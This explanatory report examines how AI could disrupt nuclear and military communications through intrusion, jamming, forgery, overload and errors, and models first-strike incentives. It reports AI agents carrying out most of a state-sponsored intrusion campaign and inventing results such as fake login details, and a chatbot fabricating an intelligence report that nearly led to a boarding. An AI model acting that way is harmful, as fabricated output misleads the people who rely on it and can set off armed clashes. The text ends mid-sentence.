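# AI disruption of military communications and the risk of nuclear escalation

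## What nuclear deterrence needs people to be able to tell each other

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by persuading the would-be attacker that the harm from retaliation would outweigh any gain. It depends on messages as much as on weapons. Governments tell rivals what they will not tolerate and promise to protect allies, and they must be able to tell their own forces when to fire and when to hold fire. Artificial intelligence (AI) can help a state interfere with all of these communications. The fear is that a government that can no longer receive messages from its rival, or contact its own submarines, becomes more likely to use nuclear weapons first.

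### Striking first and striking back

A first strike is a nuclear attack on an opponent that has not yet used nuclear weapons, and it usually aims to destroy enough of the opponent's forces to limit retaliation. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Crisis stability means that nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. It usually comes from both sides having second-strike capability, because neither then gains by going first.

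*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines how fear alone, without aggression, might produce this incentive. Each of two governments puts some small probability on a surprise attack by the other. Each knows that the other is making the same estimate and that a frightened opponent is more dangerous, so each raises its own estimate and expects the other to do the same. Schelling asked whether this spiral could trap two players who reason well and understand their predicament. The spiral depends on each side's guesses about what the other believes, and a credible message from the other side is one of the few things that can correct those guesses.

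*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* points out that specialists have never agreed on a single definition of stability, and Schelling himself gave advice at odds with stability. During the crisis over West Berlin in July 1961, he sent President Kennedy a memorandum arguing that any nuclear use should signal resolve. "Destroying the target is incidental to the message the detonation conveys," he wrote. The Pentagon official Paul Nitze saw that the Soviets might answer three weapons with six, and the Americans might answer six with twelve, until one side decided to take the advantages of a full first strike. Moscow might also have misread the signal as the start of a general war.

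Nitze's objection concerns escalation management, which means keeping a conflict from growing in scope or violence beyond what leaders intend, and being able to end it. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), from the research organisation RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Because only one side has to consider the threshold significant, a state can escalate by crossing a line it did not know was there. The obvious precaution is for the other side to say beforehand where the line is.

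Deterrence depends on communications. *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* (Bracken, 2020), on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), lists them as one of three requirements, along with capability and credibility. Capability is having the weapons and the means to deliver them, and credibility is the opponent's belief that the state would use them. Bracken judges that communications get far less thought than the other two, although soldiers know they are often the biggest military vulnerability. By the 1980s, he writes, it had become clear that the weak point in the American nuclear posture was the communications system, not the weapons. Buying more missiles did little for deterrence if an attack could stop the order to fire them.

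### Rivals, allies and one's own forces

Adversaries send each other threats, reassurance and offers to stop. A threat needs to come with some reassurance, because a rival that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to hold back. Many of these messages are routine. India and Pakistan have an agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, and Russian officials say they remain committed to the same practice with the United States. But such notice is inconsistent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), China reportedly gave Washington little notice of a submarine-launched missile test on 6 July 2026.

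After the attacks on New York and Washington on 11 September 2001, American forces prepared to move to DEFCON 3, a raised level of alert on a scale that runs from 5 in peacetime to 1 for nuclear war. Vladimir Putin wanted to know why. By the account that Bracken cites, the White House could not put him through to President Bush aboard Air Force One. Washington needed to tell Moscow only that the alert was not aimed at Russia. The failed call mattered little that day because the two governments were not in a dispute. During a confrontation, the same failure would have left Russian commanders to guess the reason for the alert, and cautious commanders tend to prepare for the worst possibility.

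Allies need to consult each other and share warnings. These messages matter most under extended deterrence, in which a nuclear-armed state promises to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) argues that visible and reliable American control over nuclear forces reassures Japan, South Korea and the members of NATO, which gives them less reason to build their own nuclear weapons. Some allies also host part of the warning system, such as the American early-warning radars in Greenland and the United Kingdom. *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019) counts nine states with nuclear weapons but fourteen with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, so several states take part in nuclear command without owning a warhead.

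Suppose the United States raises the alert of its forces in the Pacific and sends South Korea a message explaining that the purpose is to deter an attack, not to begin one. If the message does not arrive, the South Korean government will see the preparations but not know the reason for them. It may put its own forces on a war footing, which North Korea will notice, or it may conclude that the United States is acting without it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Bracken notes, American officials could not reach allies in Latin America because the telephone system could not handle the calls.

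Within a military, warnings travel up the chain of command and orders travel down it, including orders to stop, which people tend to overlook. The US Defense Department's description of the purpose of NC3, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes, covers the "termination" of nuclear operations as well as their start. Suppose two governments agree to a ceasefire after one of them has sent a launch order to a submarine. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile in flight, so if the cancellation doesn't arrive before the launch, the submarine will attack a country with which its government has just agreed to a ceasefire. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* puts the time a crew needs to launch after receiving an order at 12 minutes for a submarine and 60 seconds for a land-based missile.

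A submarine's most dependable radio link uses very low frequency signals, which carry over hundreds or thousands of miles and hold up well through nuclear explosions. But the link runs only one way, from the command post to the forces (Guerrero, 2019, *Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*). The crew cannot use it to ask for a repeat or to confirm to headquarters that they heard the message.

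### The authority to decide and the equipment that carries the decision

American doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2) from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC2 is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons, and NC3 is the sensors, links, people and procedures through which that authority reaches the forces. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, complains that people often conflate the terms.

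In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons*, from the Federation of American Scientists, traces this policy in writing to a 1948 National Security Council paper. Advisers may offer advice, but neither the generals nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service paper *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces*. Other nuclear-armed states have their own arrangements, and most publish much less about them, which is why so many examples in this field are American.

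The equipment is sprawling. Some estimates put the American architecture at 250 separate systems, many of them decades old. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, sort it into sensors, command posts, communication links, and the missiles, submarines and bombers at the far end. In a suspected attack the parts would work roughly in this order:

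1. Satellites pick up the heat of a missile launch within minutes, and ground radars then track the missile. Officers look for agreement between two sensors that work on different physical principles, so that one faulty instrument cannot raise the alarm alone.
2. Commanders confer with the president by secure line, give their assessment and set out the options.
3. If the president decides to fire, he identifies himself with codes from a card he carries, and the order goes to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces.
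4. The headquarters send the crews a short coded order that contains the plan, the time of launch and authorisation codes. The crews compare these codes with the ones in their own safes.

Nuclear forces must always be able to carry out a genuine presidential order, and no weapon must ever go off without one. Cortino and Murphy call this the "always/never" requirement. Bad communications threaten both parts of it, because a genuine order might not arrive and crews might believe a forged one.

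Authority and equipment can also fail separately. On 11 September 2001, the president kept his full legal authority but was in an aircraft without a dependable connection to his forces. The plan for protecting other leaders and keeping them in touch with the military failed for reasons that better radios would not have fixed. Bracken reports that the officials involved either did not know the plan or declined to follow it.

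### Flight times and the time left to decide

A long-range missile from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. A missile from a submarine near the American coast might take half that. According to Hays, a state attacked by a neighbour or with some hypersonic weapons would have only a few minutes of warning. Detecting the launch, holding the conference and sending the order all use up part of this time. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts estimate an American president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose.

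The ten-minute limit applies only when a large attack is on its way and the president wants to fire before it lands. The president can also wait, because submarines at sea would probably survive and bombers can leave their bases early. In a slower crisis, Shanahan points out, leaders may have days or weeks. The pressure to decide within ten minutes therefore depends on how much leaders trust their second-strike capability, which depends partly on how much they trust their communications. A government that expects to be able to reach its submarines after an attack can wait to see whether the warning is real, but if it expects to lose contact, it has a reason to decide while the lines still work.

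### Four ways a message fails

In a note, Bracken distinguishes messages that never arrive from messages that arrive with the wrong content, such as "don't fire" when the sender meant "fire". To judge the effects of AI, it helps to use a finer division, in which a message can be blocked, delayed, falsified, or lost among too many others.

A blocked message never arrives. An enemy can block one by cutting a cable, destroying a satellite, or jamming a radio signal with interference so that the receiver cannot pick it up. Putin's call to Air Force One is an example of a blocked message, though no enemy had attacked the link. The intended recipient cannot tell from the silence alone whether a message was blocked or never sent.

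Delay can make a message useless even when its content is intact. On 11 September the North American air defence command asked for a representative of the civil aviation agency to join an emergency call. He joined fourteen minutes after the first request and knew nothing about the emergency procedures. A president might have less than fourteen minutes to decide. The submarine crew in the earlier example also needs less time than that to launch, so a cancellation delayed by fourteen minutes would arrive too late to stop them.

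Falsified messages arrive on time but are wrong. Some are accidental. In November 1979, a training tape at the same air defence command produced a false warning of a Soviet attack, and officers held a first conference on it but went no further. Others are spoofing, in which someone sends a false signal or message that the receiver takes for a real one. Spoofing is much easier to detect in some kinds of message than in others. Launch orders carry codes that the crew can check against those kept in a safe, while televised statements by foreign leaders and rumours of troop movements have no such codes.

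A genuine, prompt message can also go unnoticed because too much else arrived with it. The overload may affect the lines, as it did with calls to Latin America in 1962, or the people who read the messages. Hardened links have little spare capacity. Guerrero gives the rate of the protected American satellite link under stress as 75 bits, or roughly nine characters of plain text, per second.

Guerrero uses two engineering terms: availability, which means that a system works without delay when people need it, and integrity, which means that messages are accurate and complete. Blocking and delay are losses of availability, and falsification is a loss of integrity. A message lost among many others fits neither term well, since the system may have delivered every word correctly. Eavesdropping is a different kind of harm because the message still arrives. It is useful to distinguish the four failures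 because they need different remedies. A second route works well against blocking, but it does little against a convincing forgery and can make a flood of messages worse.

AI can be a means of attack or a component of a state's own nuclear systems. Shanahan describes how it could be used to fabricate audio and video of leaders, or to write false reports that distort a rival's warning indicators. As a component, it can sort and combine the data officers use to judge whether an attack has begun. Hays thinks well-designed AI could make warning clearer and so leave more time to confer, while Shanahan worries that leaders under pressure will trust it too readily, or will not know that it shaped what they were told. It is not clear from outside how far states have built AI into these systems. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI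 directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Six months earlier, in testimony that Hays quotes, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, had spoken of "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", with a human always "in the loop".

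## Judging what AI can do to each communication link

About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on a network belonging to the American company Viasat. They got into the ground system that managed the modems and sent commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory, without touching the satellite. Customers included the Ukrainian armed forces and a German turbine maker, which lost its remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines. Britain, the United States and the European Union blamed Russia. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber-security official, at first spoke of a huge loss of communications, but months later he explained that the army had relied mainly on land lines, with the satellite link as a backup.

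The Viasat attack is a useful baseline because there is no sign that the attackers used AI. Skilled people could already cut a military link on the morning of an invasion, and the victim could cope if it had another link. AI adds to the danger if it makes such attacks easier, extends them to better-protected links, or does damage that a backup link cannot repair. It might do so in five ways: intrusion into networks, jamming that adapts to its target, forgery, overload, and mistakes by the AI that a military uses to handle its own messages.

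### Breaking into networks

An intruder gets into a network through a software flaw or a careless user, then moves from machine to machine until it reaches an important one. Most of the work is tedious: reading code, trying things that fail and keeping track of what worked. AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and act on the results, can now do much of it. Once inside, an intruder can read messages, change them or shut the system down, so intrusion threatens a state's messages to rivals, allies and its own forces.

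The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks this ability with self-contained hacking problems. It rates each problem by the time a human expert would need, then estimates the length of problem a model can solve 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a figure of 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the figure for the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded even that trend. Both solved nearly all of the longest problems, the hardest of which would take an expert 12 hours, so the test is now too easy to show their limits.

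A real attack involves solving many such problems in sequence. AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, and a simulated industrial control system, where it takes seven. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time the testers multiplied the computing power a model could use, its performance rose by a similar amount, with no sign of levelling off, so an attacker can get further by spending more on computing. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish both attacks, completing the corporate one in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten.

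These networks were small, and the models started with a foothold that a real attacker would have to gain first. AISI acknowledges that the networks also lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off an alert. The missing penalty matters most for nuclear command, because an intruder who sets off an alert before a crisis loses the access he was saving for it.

Newer models can also find ways into a system themselves. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and wrote working exploits for them. Military networks use a good deal of commercial software, so flaws of this kind can affect them too.

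Real intruders have used such tools. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to steal information from about thirty organisations, including government agencies, and had broken into a few. The company estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only four to six points in each campaign. Claude also invented results, including login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its output. No publicly known AI-run intrusion has cut a military link or come near a nuclear one.

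It is unclear which attackers gain most from AI assistance. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial, with 157 participants, of AI assistance to lower-skilled attackers. However, an intelligence service that already employs experts is a more likely threat to nuclear command than a group of amateurs. AI probably lets such a service make more attempts at once and spend less time waiting for scarce specialists.

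The tools are also spreading. The Decoder reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the leading closed models by about seven months on AISI's simulated networks. The US government's review of AI models exempts open models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic could ban the accounts behind the 2025 campaign, but no company can withdraw a model that runs on the attacker's own computers.

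### Jamming that adapts to its target

The standard defence against jamming is to hop between frequencies in an order that only the sender and receiver know, which forces the jammer to guess or to cover the whole band. If a signal hops among 1,000 channels and the jammer covers them all equally, only a thousandth of the jammer's power falls on the channel in use.

Older jammers relied on a library of known signals, and engineers had to add each new one. Machine learning lets a jammer classify an unfamiliar signal on the spot and adjust its response as the other side reacts. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme on this in 2010, called Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare. The same methods also help radio operators avoid jamming.

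*The Silent Electronic Battleground Shaping the Future of Warfare* (MacDonald and Nikolaienko, 2026) describes both sides in the Ukraine war switching frequencies to jam and to avoid jamming, and increasingly using AI for each. It is hard to tell how much the AI contributes, because armies have good reason to keep such results secret. AI may have played no part in other recent successes. The American operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, opened with electronic warfare that left Venezuelan forces unable to see or communicate, but the Journal's reporters do not credit AI for that.

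Communications within a military are most at risk, above all the radios of ships, aircraft and ground units. Allies who share those radio links would lose them too. Nuclear orders are better protected, for physical reasons that AI cannot change. AI can choose where to direct a jammer's power but cannot increase that power. Very low frequency signals to submarines have wavelengths of ten kilometres or more, and a jamming transmitter strong enough to drown them out over an ocean would be enormous and easy to find. The protected satellite link hops between frequencies in a sequence generated by a secret key, which leaves AI no pattern to learn. One drawback of this protection is a very low data rate.

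So adaptive jamming is more likely to cut off the conventional forces around the nuclear forces than the nuclear forces themselves. A president might still be able to send a launch order after losing contact with the destroyer captain who could report whether the fighting has stopped.

### Forged voices, documents and signals

Cloning a voice now takes only a short recording and a cheap program. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that his staff had made AI fakes of him as a prank, and that outsiders probably could not have told the difference. "AI has made deception scalable," a military counter-intelligence official said in Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026).

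In mid-2025, an impostor posing as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio set up an account on the messaging app Signal and contacted three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress. At least two of them received voice messages in an AI imitation of Rubio's voice. The State Department warned its posts by cable. American officials called the attempts unsophisticated and unsuccessful, but the impostor reached ministers on an app that many officials use for business, and nothing on that channel required proof of identity. How leaders might authenticate such messages is a matter for hotline design.

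Forgers have also targeted soldiers. In March 2022, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. It was poorly made, and Zelensky answered it the same day with his own video.

Forged documents may spread further than faked faces, since readers have fewer clues to judge them by. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian influence campaign whose operators had used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. OpenAI said some of the campaign's claims spread so far that officials denied them. Impersonating another country's officials is not new to state services, and AI may play only a small part in it. In *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, Lyngaas describes Chinese operators who allegedly posed as US immigration officers to frighten a dissident, and reports that the official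 who revealed the operation had been using ChatGPT as a diary.

Forging a radio or sensor signal takes different skills. A Ukrainian unit says it used radio signals to bring down two Russian ballistic missiles over Kyiv this year, and around that time phones in the city showed their location as Peru. The published account doesn't attribute this to AI. A more worrying attack would feed false readings to the software that interprets warning data. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) warn in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* that an adversary might falsify the data used to train such software or the data it later receives. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this against a working missile-warning system.

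Launch orders carry codes, so even a perfect imitation of the president's voice would not launch a missile. Forgery is a greater threat to messages that come before an order, such as calls between allies.

Voice cloning can do harm even when nobody is fooled. Once officials know that any voice could be a clone, they have reason to doubt real ones. Bradley worried that this loss of trust would weaken the "unity of effort" needed to deter an attack. Putin's call of 11 September 2001 failed to connect. The same call might go through today, but the person who answered might wonder whether the voice was AI-generated.

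### More reports than a staff can check

It takes seconds to make up a report and perhaps an hour to disprove it. AI makes fabrication almost effortless, so an attacker can delay a real report by flooding a watch team with false ones, even if nobody believes them. Suppose a team can check 20 reports an hour. If 15 arrive, it can check them all. But if 200 arrive, and only one matters and nothing distinguishes it from the rest, the team has a one-in-ten chance of reaching it within the hour.

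In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that warnings, images and interpretations can now arrive faster than people can digest them. This applies to true reports as well as false ones. In their hypothetical exercise, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official takes the movement for possible preparation for an attack. The message lacks the context he would need to judge whether such movement is routine.

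The evidence comes from a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States could win. One group could instead choose a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 31.6% supported it. Another group was offered a strike that would kill 2 million, and 27.6% supported it. When participants later saw both strikes together, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but 40% now backed one or the other. Support changed with the options presented, even though the casualty figures were explicit throughout.

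That is good evidence that accurate information does not guarantee sound judgement. It is weaker evidence about overload, since the researchers varied the options, not the number of reports, and the participants were members of the public who had no queue of warnings to handle. An analysis republished by the Genetic Literacy Project (2026) argues that fakes "systematically overload analytical capacity" and shorten the time for decisions. This is a reasonable forecast, but no public case shows an attacker overwhelming a command staff with AI-made reports.

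A civilian case shows the mechanism on a small scale. The volunteers who maintain curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. In January 2026 their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced the end of the payments because plausible AI-written reports of nonexistent flaws were taking up the team's time. The people who sent them were hoping for a reward and had not set out to attack the project.

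Militaries also overload themselves with information. An American intelligence official told Defense One that operators now draw on dozens, "if not thousands", of data sources, with updates every 15 minutes. The overload mainly affects warnings moving up the chain of command, but a reassuring message from a rival or a question from an ally can get lost in the same queue. The obvious remedy is to have AI sort the reports, but that carries its own risk.

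### Mistakes by a military's own AI

Language models summarise and translate by producing likely wording, and they write just as fluently when they are wrong. Even without enemy interference, a summary can drop a "not" or add a detail that was not in the original message. The officer who reads the summary usually does not see the original.

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), the military planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board it and aircraft were already in the air when officials rechecked where the report had come from. An analyst in a special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence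 on the ship's manifest, and the chatbot had combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst had then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report.

The account rests on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. If the account is right, no other publicly known AI error in a military's own reporting has come as close to causing an armed clash between nuclear powers. One source told Lillis and Cohen that the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement, and a boarding might have led to nothing worse than a diplomatic protest. The second use of AI deserves as much attention as the first, because the standard format removed the signs that a machine had drawn the conclusion, so the commanders had no reason to be suspicious.

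In a tabletop exercise that Wehsener and colleagues ran for their 2023 study, players trusted human advisers more than machines. Three years later, several of CNN's sources thought young analysts were too ready to believe AI tools. Both can be true, because leaders may discount advice they know came from a machine but accept the same advice when an analyst passes it on under his own name. Shanahan wants governments to examine AI in conventional sensors and intelligence systems because information from those systems reaches nuclear decision-makers even if nuclear command itself uses no AI.

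A second case from the same war is harder to interpret. On 28 February 2026, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) presents the strike as a warning about relying on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. But the investigators' findings, as summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, point to an analyst's note that others missed and to computer systems that did not exchange data. Those are ordinary communication failures, and better software might have prevented them. The strike is therefore poor evidence that AI garbles messages, though it does show that people can die when a correction fails to arrive.

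There is no public record of AI garbling a nuclear warning or a message between nuclear rivals. A foreign ministry that translates by machine could plausibly misread a carefully worded threat, since small differences in wording matter so much in diplomacy.

### Why nuclear links are harder targets

Much of the equipment for nuclear orders is old. Until 2019, part of the network that carries launch orders used eight-inch floppy disks. Age protects the equipment because many American systems are analogue and have little software for an intruder to corrupt. The networks are also not connected to the internet. An order can travel by satellite, land line, aircraft or low-frequency radio, so an attacker who wants to stop it must defeat them all at about the same time.

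Redundant links offer strong protection if they fail independently. If an attacker has a 20% chance of cutting each of five such links, the chance of cutting all five is 0.2⁵, or about three in ten thousand. But if the links share software and the attacker finds a flaw in it, that chance rises towards 20%.

Modernisation brings risks as well as benefits because new systems will rely more on software. Wehsener and colleagues expect upgrades to bring new weaknesses, though they presume that Strategic Command would have procedures to limit them. They also doubt that isolating a system from the internet is enough to protect it. The Stuxnet malware damaged Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection, and in the SolarWinds intrusion of 2020 attackers got in through a supplier. They recommend an "assume breach" approach, which means designing the system as if an intruder were already inside.

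But Stuxnet took years to prepare and targeted only one plant. Secret access to a nuclear network would be hard to gain and just as hard to keep. Routine maintenance may close the gap the intruder used. He cannot rehearse the attack on the real system without risking discovery, and he will probably lose his access once he uses it. An attacker who needs the link to fail on a particular day, possibly years away, is relying on many things staying the same until then. AI might help him get back in faster after losing access. The published tests do not measure that or whether a model can stay hidden for months.

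Defenders have AI too. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used leading models to look for faulty settings in a test version of the institute's cloud platform, and found and fixed several real problems. In November 2026 OpenAI released a model for finding software flaws and writing the repairs, and according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, access is expanding for trusted defenders. Defenders have the advantage of seeing their own code. In nuclear command, though, engineers must test every change because the system must never fail, so a flaw that AI finds in an afternoon could stay open for a year.

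AI could also make the warnings themselves more reliable. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks by an object's speed, shape and altitude, and proposals to use AI to detect abnormal readings from failing sensors. Faulty equipment has caused several nuclear false alarms, so such software would be valuable if it works. On the battlefield, Ukrainian and Russian units that use AI to avoid jamming are in effect rerouting their own traffic. Tech Brew (2024) reports that Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution has suggested AI might draft instructions for units that have lost all contact, a modern version of the sealed orders that submarines carried.

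The case against alarm is strong at present for launch orders, but much weaker for the communications that surround them. Intelligence reports pass through ordinary software, ministers use commercial apps, and rival governments send many of their messages to each other on television. *Lost Signals* (Murphy, 2026) argues that new technologies also threaten hotlines, the standing direct links that governments keep for crises. AI is most likely to affect nuclear decisions by misleading leaders who are still able to launch.

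### The five routes compared

In the table, "demonstrated" means that by late 2026 there was a documented case of AI helping to disrupt, or try to disrupt, that kind of message. All of these cases involved conventional or diplomatic messages, not nuclear orders. "Plausible" means the ingredients exist but no public case combines them. "Speculative" means success would take access or abilities for which there is no public evidence.

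| Route | Between rivals | Between allies | Within a state's own forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into networks | Plausible: AI-run intrusions have reached government agencies, but only to steal information | Plausible: the Viasat attackers cut a shared commercial network without AI | Speculative for nuclear orders; plausible for conventional ones |
| Adaptive jamming | Speculative: no known case against a direct link between governments | Plausible: allies share some military radio and satellite links | Demonstrated on battlefield radios in Ukraine; speculative for nuclear orders |
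| Forgery | Plausible: faked leaks have drawn official denials, but no known fake has passed as a rival's private message | Demonstrated as an attempt: the false Rubio contacted foreign ministers, whose countries remain unnamed | Demonstrated as an attempt: the Zelensky video; speculative for coded launch orders |
| Overload | Plausible: a genuine reassurance could go unread | Plausible: an ally's question could wait too long | Plausible: staffs already struggle with their own data |
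| Errors by a military's own AI | Plausible: machine translation could distort a threat or an offer | Plausible: a false report could pass to allies as sound intelligence | Demonstrated: the report on the Chinese ship; plausible for nuclear warning |

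## Working out whether lost contact makes striking first more attractive

Losing contact changes what leaders expect to lose if they strike and if they wait, but it does not in itself give a government a reason to use nuclear weapons. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) sets out a simple way to compare the two options. Ellsberg called his framework, at most, "a machine for asking useful questions".

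### The threshold for striking first

Let p be a government's estimate of the chance that its rival will attack first. Let F be the loss it expects if it strikes first, and S the loss it expects if the rival does. For now, assume that peace costs nothing. Striking then costs F for certain. Waiting costs S with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages out at p × S. Striking looks better than waiting when

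p × S > F, or p > F/S.

Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". If F is 80 and S is 100, the threshold is 0.80, so striking first would make sense only if leaders thought an attack was at least 80% likely. These numbers and all those that follow are illustrative. Nobody can measure such losses, and only the ratio between them matters.

If striking first would be as bad for a government as being struck, the threshold reaches 1, and the government would gain nothing by striking first even if it were certain of an attack. Ellsberg wanted American forces to put Soviet leaders in that position.

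The assumption that peace brings no losses often fails in a war. If waiting means a conventional defeat with a loss of N, the threshold becomes (F − N)/(S − N). With F at 80, S at 100 and N at 50, it falls from 0.80 to 0.60. This matters because adaptive jamming is more likely to cut off conventional forces than nuclear ones. A government that is losing a conventional war because its ships and ground units cannot communicate has less to lose by launching a nuclear strike, even if its nuclear links work perfectly.

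### How disruption changes the numbers

A vulnerable command system would increase S even though retaliation cannot undo the first blow. A government that cannot reach its forces after an attack cannot destroy the missiles its rival has held back, and it has nothing to offer in exchange for a ceasefire. It therefore expects to lose more from being struck first, say 120 instead of 100.

F consists mainly of the rival's retaliation. An attacker may hope for decapitation, killing the rival's leaders or cutting them off so that their forces receive no orders. If he is confident it will work, he expects fewer missiles in return, and F might fall from 80 to 40.

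| Illustrative case | F | S | Threshold (F/S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both command systems secure | 80 | 100 | 0.80 |
| One's own command vulnerable | 80 | 120 | 0.67 |
| Confident of cutting the rival's command | 40 | 100 | 0.40 |
| Both of these together | 40 | 120 | 0.33 |

A leader's confidence that he can cut off the rival's command has the larger effect here. That partly reflects the numbers chosen, but there is also reason to expect it in practice, because being struck first is already a catastrophe and S has limited room to grow, whereas F could fall from a catastrophe to something a reckless leader thinks his country could survive. S would have to double to 200 to lower the threshold to 0.40 on its own.

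The threshold of 0.40 also applies only if the attacker is nearly certain he can cut the rival's command. Suppose he thinks he has a 20% chance, as he might if the rival's backup links shared a software flaw. His expected loss is then 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 80, or 72, and the threshold is 0.72. At even odds it is 0.60. Because nuclear links are so hard to cut, a well-informed attacker's threshold should stay near the top of this range.

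But leaders act on what they believe. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes early "hype periods" in which people overestimate how well a technology works. A leader whose advisers have oversold an AI-assisted cyber weapon may decide as if F were 40, then suffer a loss of 80.

A weakness on one side can lower both sides' thresholds for striking first. If country A can cut country B's command, A's threshold falls to 0.40 because A expects less retaliation, and B's falls to 0.67 because B expects to lose more by waiting. Ellsberg found the same pattern in a proposal to base unprotected, slow-reacting missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could have destroyed them without warning, so they would have added little to American retaliation. They would, however, have made an American first strike more damaging, which would have given American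 leaders more to gain from striking first and Soviet leaders more to fear from waiting.

Covert access to a rival's command network resembles those missiles because it is most useful to the side that attacks first. A backup radio link is more like the submarines Ellsberg preferred, because it helps a country retaliate but cannot disarm anyone.

The remaining term, p, is above zero even when the rival wants peace. *Threat That Leaves Something to Chance* (Schelling, 1980) argues that a government can get into a major war partly by accident, through "faulty information, faulty communication, misunderstanding", panic or mechanical failure. Disruption makes several of these more likely. It can also remove evidence that would lower p. How much an outage alone should raise p depends on how often the line fails for innocent reasons.

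Even if p stays below the threshold, the gap between the average losses from waiting and from striking matters. With p at 0.10 and both command systems secure, the average loss is 10 from waiting and 80 from striking. In the worst case in the table, the losses are 12 and 40, so the advantage of waiting shrinks from 70 to 28. Ellsberg expected leaders with a large gap to take more care over false alarms, hasty decisions and unauthorised acts by subordinates, and to be less likely to change their minds after one piece of bad news.

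### Fear of the other side's fear

So far p has been a fixed number. In the spiral of fear that Schelling studied, p depends partly on what the rival fears. He compares this to a homeowner with a gun meeting an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

In the first model Schelling built to test this, each player scores 1 if nobody attacks, 0 if both attack at once, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack and −0.5 for suffering one. Each also has a known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. If that chance is 0.2 for both players, a policy of not attacking is worth 0.64 to each and attacking is worth 0.40, so both hold back. If it is 0.8, not attacking is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.10, so both attack. Attacking becomes the better choice once the chance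 passes 0.5.

The model therefore has a sharp threshold instead of a gradual spiral. If each player's probability of attacking irrationally is below 0.5, both take the risk into account and stay calm. If even one player's probability is above 0.5, war is certain, because the other attacks in self-defence and the first, foreseeing this, attacks as well.

Schelling also found that both players can be safer if the frightened one cannot launch a surprise attack. In one of his examples, removing that ability leaves neither player with a motive to attack. Similarly, a government may be better off if it cannot cut off its rival's communications, provided the rival knows it cannot.

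Other theorists have built the gradual spiral in as an assumption. A survey, *International Relations Applications of Game Theory*, describes a 1989 model by Barry Nalebuff in which each government's fear of attack depends on how much it thinks the other fears one. An event in the crisis then pushes both fears up until they settle at a new level. The simplest version of this idea is

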